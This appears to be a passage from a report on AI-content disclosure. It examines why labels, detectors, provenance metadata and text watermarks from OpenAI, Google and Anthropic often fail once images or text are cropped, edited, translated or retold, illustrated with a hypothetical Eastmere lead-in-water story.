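When a copy has lost its label, a person who doubts it can still try a detector. In August 2026, as the EU and California duties on AI providers took effect, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, checked 13 large providers of AI images, video and audio. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the remaining six had a detector that correctly identified all the test images from its own generator. Some of the other 12 providers may have launched or improved detectors before the EU's 2 December deadline for older systems.

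These detectors look for a company's own marks, so they depend on those marks surviving. In July, Indicator described a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed 22 of 40 Meta AI images after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. People often crop pictures to fit a screen or cut out a caption. An EBU guide for journalists warns that heavy compression, filters or edits can also interfere with SynthID, which anyone can check through Gemini, Chrome or Google Search. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found a different problem when it uploaded a second file in the same Gemini chat and the SynthID check seemed to repeat its result for the first.

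A positive result from such a detector is strong evidence that AI made or altered the file, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the file may come from another company's generator or may have lost its mark. A parent in Eastmere who wanted to check the newscast would have to guess which company's tool to try. SynthID's spread to images from OpenAI and Runway should make the guess easier.

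Another type of detector needs no marks because it looks for traces of AI in the picture, but it also fails on some copies. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the real cases that its deepfake response team analysed gave no reliable result, partly because the files were of poor quality. Repeated saving and reposting lowers the quality further, so these detectors often work worst on the copies that most need checking.

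### Objections to provenance metadata

If platforms dropped less metadata, more labels would survive. There are four main objections to relying on it.

The most basic objection to provenance metadata is that a file's origin doesn't settle whether its message is true, since a genuine photograph can have a false caption. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) stress that Content Credentials describe a file's history and don't prove that it represents real events, and they complain that some promoters have implied otherwise. The objection is correct, but it is more a reason to avoid overselling the metadata than a reason to drop it, since an accurate history is still useful to a fact-checker.

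Golaszewski and colleagues also doubt that the history is reliable. Their independent security review concluded that the standard falls short of its own goals, that approved checking tools sometimes give different results for the same image, and that credentials can expire. An image from an Arizona election office's pilot scheme passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. They call the idea promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. That advice matters for a newsroom deciding whether to publish a picture of a bombing. It matters less when a platform uses the metadata to add an AI label, because few people would forge a record to make their own picture look AI-generated.

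Privacy is the objection that concerns news most directly. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines how the metadata could expose the people who make or share recordings. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells one of its scenarios. A documentary filmmaker who uses no AI installs editing software that asks for her name and email and, by default, attaches her account details to every file she exports. When she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, the file contains her name.

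The scenario is hypothetical, and the setting that exposes her is optional. But even without a careless export, locations, times and device details spread over months of published work could identify someone. WITNESS (2026) lists journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among the people most exposed. It was involved in work on the EU's code of practice and generally supports transparency rules, so it objects to careless design, not to labelling itself.

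Platforms that drop all metadata protect such sources by accident. It would be better to keep the record that AI made a file, which is all an AI label needs, and remove the fields that identify a person. A newsroom that wants to prove it took a photograph must identify itself, but it can choose whether to do so.

Real photographs can also be wrongly labeled as AI-made. In 2024 Instagram put "Made with AI" on photographs that people had only retouched, because some Photoshop tools left AI marks in the file. After complaints it changed the wording to "AI info", as PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported. The problem returned in 2026. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) described users who got an "AI Content" label after using the background remover in Canva, a design app, while obviously AI-made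 pictures had no label. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) reported the same failures in Spain.

These are users' complaints, so they don't measure how often false labels occur. One cause seems to be that a mark can record the use of an AI tool but not how much the tool changed. A false label harms a news photographer because readers tend to doubt a picture they think AI made. Platforms that label more aggressively to catch more fakes will probably make this mistake more often.

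### Changes at X and Meta

As of August 2026, X was the only one of the four audited platforms that did not require users to declare AI-made content. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram required users to declare realistic AI-made content, though Instagram's rule left out still images. Meta, Instagram's owner, gave an image of a person riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label.

In November, X showed advertisers new AI labels that it is testing. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that software applies the labels automatically and that they show whether and how AI was used in a post. Creators can dispute a label, and X hopes to use their feedback to train the system. A label that distinguishes a retouched photograph from an invented scene would address the complaints about Instagram, if the software can tell them apart. Hutchinson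 suggests that people may be less likely to reshare labelled posts, but in experiments, labels that only disclosed the use of AI had almost no effect on what people said they would share.

Meta's change is larger and already in force. Since 2 December, Instagram and Facebook have required an "AI content" label on realistic AI-made images, video and audio, and posts without one can lose their place in recommendations. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) notes that still images are newly included. Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Meta notifies the person who posted the item, who can add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly leave labels off will stop appearing in recommendations to new people. Cartoonish content and lightly edited pictures need no label.

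The rule gives people a reason to declare AI use, which they lacked when a label could only lose them attention. It also appears to apply to whoever posts the content, including reposters, whom Article 50 of the AI Act leaves out. According to InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026), Meta will warn people as they upload if it finds a watermark or another sign of AI, so someone who didn't know a clip was AI-made could find out then.

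All of this depends on Meta finding the AI content. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that the company told users its systems "may not always get this right". Detection is easiest for a new file from a well-known generator and hardest for a copy that has lost its marks. The penalty could therefore mainly affect people who post AI content carelessly, while a fake that has passed through several apps keeps its full reach. Dupré is also sceptical about enforcement because *Futurism* has repeatedly found that Meta failed to remove abusive AI videos.

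Meta is also introducing a label for pictures taken with a camera, starting with those taken in the Instagram app and later including those from other apps. This approach doesn't depend on detecting fakes, but copying a picture can remove this label too. A genuine photograph of an inspector at an Eastmere school would probably lose its camera label in a screenshot, and would then look no different from an AI-generated picture that had lost its own label.

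## Can a disclosure stay with text that is copied or retold?

A parent who copies four sentences of the *Eastmere Courier*'s story into a group chat leaves behind any notice by the headline that AI wrote it. Pasted text has no image to hold a watermark and no file to hold metadata, so the only mark that can travel with it is a pattern in the choice of words. AI providers have started adding these patterns because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks. The pattern is lost when the words change, so a summary or a conversation can repeat all of the article's claims without the mark.

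### How a mark can travel in the words

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Often several words would work equally well. A sentence about Eastmere's taps can continue with "found" or "detected" and mean the same thing, and the model normally picks one at random. A text watermark biases these choices to leave a trace. In the simplest method, which Stan describes, a secret key splits the candidates for the next word into two groups, and the model favours one group. The split changes as the text goes on, so the model doesn't keep favouring the same words. Readers don't notice the bias, but software with the key can recreate each split and count how often the text uses a favoured word.

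People who write without AI also use favoured words, by chance. The detector therefore works out how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of words, G is the number of favoured ones, and g is the share expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of favoured words, and the denominator is the usual size of a chance surplus. If the favoured and unfavoured groups are the same size, g is 0.5, and an unmarked passage of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. If it contains 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2.

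| Text | Words | Favoured words | z | Unmarked texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passage | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | Fewer than 1 in 50,000 |
| Quotation from it | 20 | 13 | 1.3 | About 13% |
| Same passage inside 600 unmarked words | 800 | 430 | 2.1 | About 2% |

Favoured words make up 65% of both the passage and the quotation. The quotation scores lower because it is short, and 13 favoured words out of 20 is an ordinary result of chance, like 13 heads in 20 coin tosses. At this rate the score, z, is 0.3 times the square root of the number of words, so doubling it takes four times as much text.

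In the last row, a reporter has put the passage into a longer article. About 300 of her own 600 words are favoured, as expected by chance, so they increase the chance variation without adding to the surplus. A detector set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked texts requires a z of at least 2.33, so it would miss both the article and the quotation.

A better detector could check the article in stretches, since the marked passage would still score 4.2 on its own. But checking many stretches makes a high score by chance more likely, so the threshold has to rise. This method also fails when the AI's sentences are scattered through the article, and it doesn't help when a quotation is too short. Short quotations and articles that mix human and AI writing will often escape detection, even if nobody tried to hide anything.

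The EU's rules make some allowance for this. According to the United Nations University, the glossary of the EU's code of practice excludes texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most of what people paste into a chat or quote in a post is shorter than that.

### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the company's own measurements at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. For psychology text, the detection rate was roughly 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. Detection was much lower for mathematics, where often only one next word is correct.

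The example above is therefore a little optimistic. If 65% of the words were favoured, the formula would predict that a detector catches about 92% of 150-word passages, but OpenAI measured 80% at roughly that length. OpenAI's published results, as Rijo reports them, don't cover news. News copy probably falls between psychology and mathematics, because a model has no choice about names, dates and figures but can vary the words between them.

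Editing reduced detection much more than shortening did, to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. The drop was probably so steep because a watermark key usually uses the last few words as well as the next one, so changing one word also spoils the check on the words after it. If the key uses the three preceding words and an editor changes a quarter of the words at random, a word still counts as evidence only if it and the three before it are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The score for the 200-word passage would then fall from 4.2 to 1.3, and a detector would catch about 16% of such passages.

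That is close to OpenAI's figure, but partly by luck, because the three words are an assumption. Editors also tend to rewrite some sentences and leave others unchanged, which preserves more of the pattern than random changes do. An ordinary newsroom edit of AI-generated text may therefore remove less of the mark than the 17% suggests, but a thorough edit could remove most of it.

The figures also limit how much anyone should rely on a positive result. If 90 of 1,000 passages carry the mark, a detector with 80% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 72 of them and about 9 of the other 910, so 89% of the passages it flags are marked. If editors have changed a quarter of the words in every marked passage, it flags only about 15 of them, along with the same 9 unmarked ones. Only 63% of the flagged passages are then marked, and the detector misses the other 75 marked passages.

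OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Rijo writes that OpenAI found textGrain as good as or better than the other methods it tried, including Google's, but gave no figures for the comparison.

### Who marks text, and who can check it

The largest providers differ in where they apply their marks. OpenAI said in October that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, it leaves ChatGPT text unmarked by default. Business customers who build on its models can turn on the watermark for some of those models. An operator outside Europe could therefore fill a sham newspaper with unmarked ChatGPT articles that people in the EU could read.

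Google started earlier. Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, and Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* dates Google's marking of text from its Gemini model to the same year. SynthID-Text uses the key to replace the random number that would otherwise settle each word choice, rather than favouring one group of words. In Every's example, if the model gives "huge" a 70% chance, the method still picks "huge" about 70% of the time, and the detector looks for more matches with the key's choices than chance would produce. The formula above doesn't describe this method exactly, but the same limits apply, because short passages offer few choices to compare.

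The difference matters mostly for the quality of the writing, because favouring certain words may lead a model to choose a worse one, while changing only its source of randomness shouldn't. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes how Google tested this by marking some of Gemini's answers and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly, and neither did people's judgements when they compared marked and unmarked answers side by side. Readers can't see the mark, so it isn't a presentation cue and can't affect their trust in an article until somebody runs a check and tells them the result.

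Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text. It does this worldwide because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit the watermark to one region. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic described the watermark as a feature of future models, but by early December the list in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* included 19 models, some of them released well before August. The watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer has changed the settings that control how varied the model's wording is.

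No public detector exists for Claude's text. The free checker in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads only the signed metadata in files such as images. Text detection is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, media companies, fact-checkers and independent researchers, plus some businesses that have to check their own output. OpenAI also restricts its text detector, granting access case by case to approved researchers and expert organisations.

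OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and audio for both metadata and a hidden watermark. The company is more cautious about text, and Rijo reports that it cited the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. That is a fair reason, since a public tool that cleared 83% of lightly rewritten AI passages would mislead many people. But it leaves the parent in Eastmere with no tool to use. A local reporter might get access through a fact-checking organisation, if there is time to apply before the story spreads through the town.

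### What a detected mark means

A mark shows only that Claude may have processed a passage. A person may have written the original and asked Claude to translate or summarise it, and somebody may have changed the text or combined it with other material afterwards. Anthropic also says that a passage by Claude can lack a detectable mark if it is very short, if it comes from a model or product without marking support, or if somebody has heavily edited, paraphrased or translated it or mixed it into other writing.

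A mark also doesn't show whether text is accurate, so it can be misused. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study by an independent expert for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) points out that a mark robust enough to survive editing will also survive malicious editing. If Claude wrote an accurate article stating that inspectors found no lead in Eastmere's taps, somebody could delete "no" and present the result as Claude's. The surviving mark would make it seem that Anthropic had produced a false story.

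Nobody can forge the signature on signed metadata, but the metadata works only in file formats that have room for it and is lost when someone copies the text. Puccetti found that existing methods come close to meeting each of the law's requirements separately, but none meets them all. Combining a watermark with metadata helps, though someone can still strip the metadata and alter the watermarked text.

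Each company's detector also recognises only its own mark. Puccetti proposes a central service, run by a trusted authority, that would look for signed metadata and then send the text to every participating provider's detector, so readers would only have to check a text once. But using more detectors produces more false alarms. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human writing, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag about 10% of it, so the service would have to set stricter thresholds and would miss more marked text. It would also miss text from models that anyone can download and modify, which Puccetti treats as a harder problem.

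### Marks on people's own writing

The main complaint about Claude's watermark, raised by Stan on 13 August, is that it marks people's own writing even when Claude has only corrected the grammar. Anthropic replied the next day. The watermark can act only on words that Claude chooses, and when Claude corrects grammar it copies nearly all of the writer's words, so very little of the text can carry the mark.

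The arithmetic supports Anthropic here. Suppose Claude changes 40 words of a reporter's 600-word column, and 26 of those 40 are favoured. The other 560 words split evenly, so the column contains 306 favoured words where chance would give 300, and z is about 0.5. Roughly a third of unmarked columns would score at least that high. A detector would therefore almost never catch a piece that Claude had only proofread, despite what the warnings in August implied.

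Translation is different, because Claude chooses every word. If a reporter interviews the inspectors, writes the story in Lithuanian and has Claude translate it into English, the result has 600 marked words and, at the same 65% rate, a z of about 7.3, which is above any sensible detection threshold. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the mark, although the Commission's guidelines count translation among the uses that don't need one. Heavy editing lies in between, and Anthropic acknowledges that a detector can't tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

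So the complaint is weak for proofreading and strong for translation. It is strongest for journalists who report in one language and publish in another, and for people who write in a second language and rely on AI to fix whole sentences. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes OpenAI's concern in 2024, before the company had marked any text, that watermarks could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

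One reply to the complaint is that the mark means only that Claude was involved, which is true of a translation. A careful fact-checker would accept that, but an editor who runs a freelancer's story through a detector and gets a positive result might not. Readers who see a bare "AI-generated" label tend to assume that AI worked unsupervised, and editors may assume the same. Restricting access to the detectors limits this harm for now. If the companies open them to everyone, as Anthropic plans to do gradually, translators will need a way to show what they did, such as providing the original text.

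### AI summaries

A watermark is tied to specific wording, so it doesn't follow the information when someone rewords it. If a parent asks Claude to summarise an honest, human-written report, the summary carries a mark. If a neighbour reads an article that Claude made up and describes it in an email, the email carries none. In both cases, the presence or absence of a mark gives a fact-checker some evidence about who chose the latest words, but none about where the claim came from.

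A visible label can also be lost when a chatbot summarizes an article. The "AI" notice on a news page may be an icon beside the headline, which a program that extracts the article's text could easily miss. Even when the notice is in the text, the chatbot may leave it out of a three-sentence summary. The answer might read "The *Eastmere Courier* reports that inspectors found lead at three schools", which keeps the newspaper's name, the cue most likely to raise trust, but omits the notice that would have lowered it.

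How often a disclosure survives copying or retelling is unknown, but related evidence is discouraging. Studies from 2025 by Hagar and colleagues, Johansen and Baumann, and the EBU all found that AI tools often omit or obscure a claim's sources and context, and Full Fact still found uneven attribution in 2026.

These studies measured the loss of sources and context, not of AI notices. A notice seems at least as easy to lose as a source, since the claim still makes sense without it. But a developer could tell a chatbot to look for such notices and repeat them, which would be much simpler than teaching it to judge which sources matter.

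### Retelling by people

Suppose the *Courier*'s article read, "Preliminary tests suggest there may be lead in the tap water at three schools, the town's water officer said," with an AI notice above it. A parent who read it might tell a friend, "They've found lead in the water at the schools." Most people would put it that way, and the parent hasn't lied. But the friend hears a possibility stated as fact, with no mention of the preliminary tests, the officer or the AI.

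People would forget many notices even if no one deliberately left them out. In the main experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 18% of participants misremembered the tag on their headlines. If 82% of people remembered the notice at each step and all of them passed it on, it would reach 55% of people after three steps and 37% after five. If only half of those who remembered it mentioned it, 7% would hear it after three steps.

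These chains are invented, and only one number in them was measured. They assume that each person is equally likely to pass the notice on, but a parent who finds the AI notice the most interesting part of the story may tell everyone about it. Still, the calculation suggests that a notice would need to be both memorable and worth mentioning to get through even a few conversations, and "AI helped write this article" is neither.

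Losing a notice does not always change belief by much. A plain AI label lowers perceived accuracy by no more than about 5% of the rating scale in most experiments, so a friend who never hears of it should believe the story only slightly more. Other losses matter more:

- A "False" label or a specific warning that a video is a deepfake lowers belief further, so more belief can come back when it disappears. Viewers who are still influenced by a video they know to be fake, as many were in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, might well pass on the accusation without the warning.
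- A caveat such as "preliminary" or "may" is part of the claim. Once it has gone, the friend believes something that the article never stated.
- The loss of a source can push belief either way. A claim from a relevant institution becomes less believable without its source, but a rumour that began with a stranger becomes more so.

A disclosure may also lose its effect over time. If the sleeper effect applies to AI labels, a reader who discounted a labelled story could forget the label and repeat the story with more confidence a month later. But Hovland and Weiss found the effect with human sources, and an AI label has only a small initial effect, so there is little discount to wear off.

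In all the experiments on AI labels described here, the people who answered the questions had read or watched the material themselves. None followed a label through several retellings and measured what the last person believed. A direct test would pass the same story down two sets of chains, each person retelling it to the next, with an AI notice on the original in only one set. If belief at the end was the same in both sets, the notice had no effect on later audiences, even if it worked on the first reader. A third set, with a caveat written into the claim itself, would show whether wording lasts longer than a notice.

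A disclosure probably lasts longer in copied text when it is part of the sentence, because people can't easily paste the sentence without it. Reporters already name sources this way, as in "inspectors said", and a newsroom could do the same with AI when it matters to the claim: "an AI summary of the council's test results, which the *Courier* has not checked, lists three schools". That sentence is clumsy, and a neighbour retelling the story would still shorten it, but a passage pasted into a group chat would include the warning.
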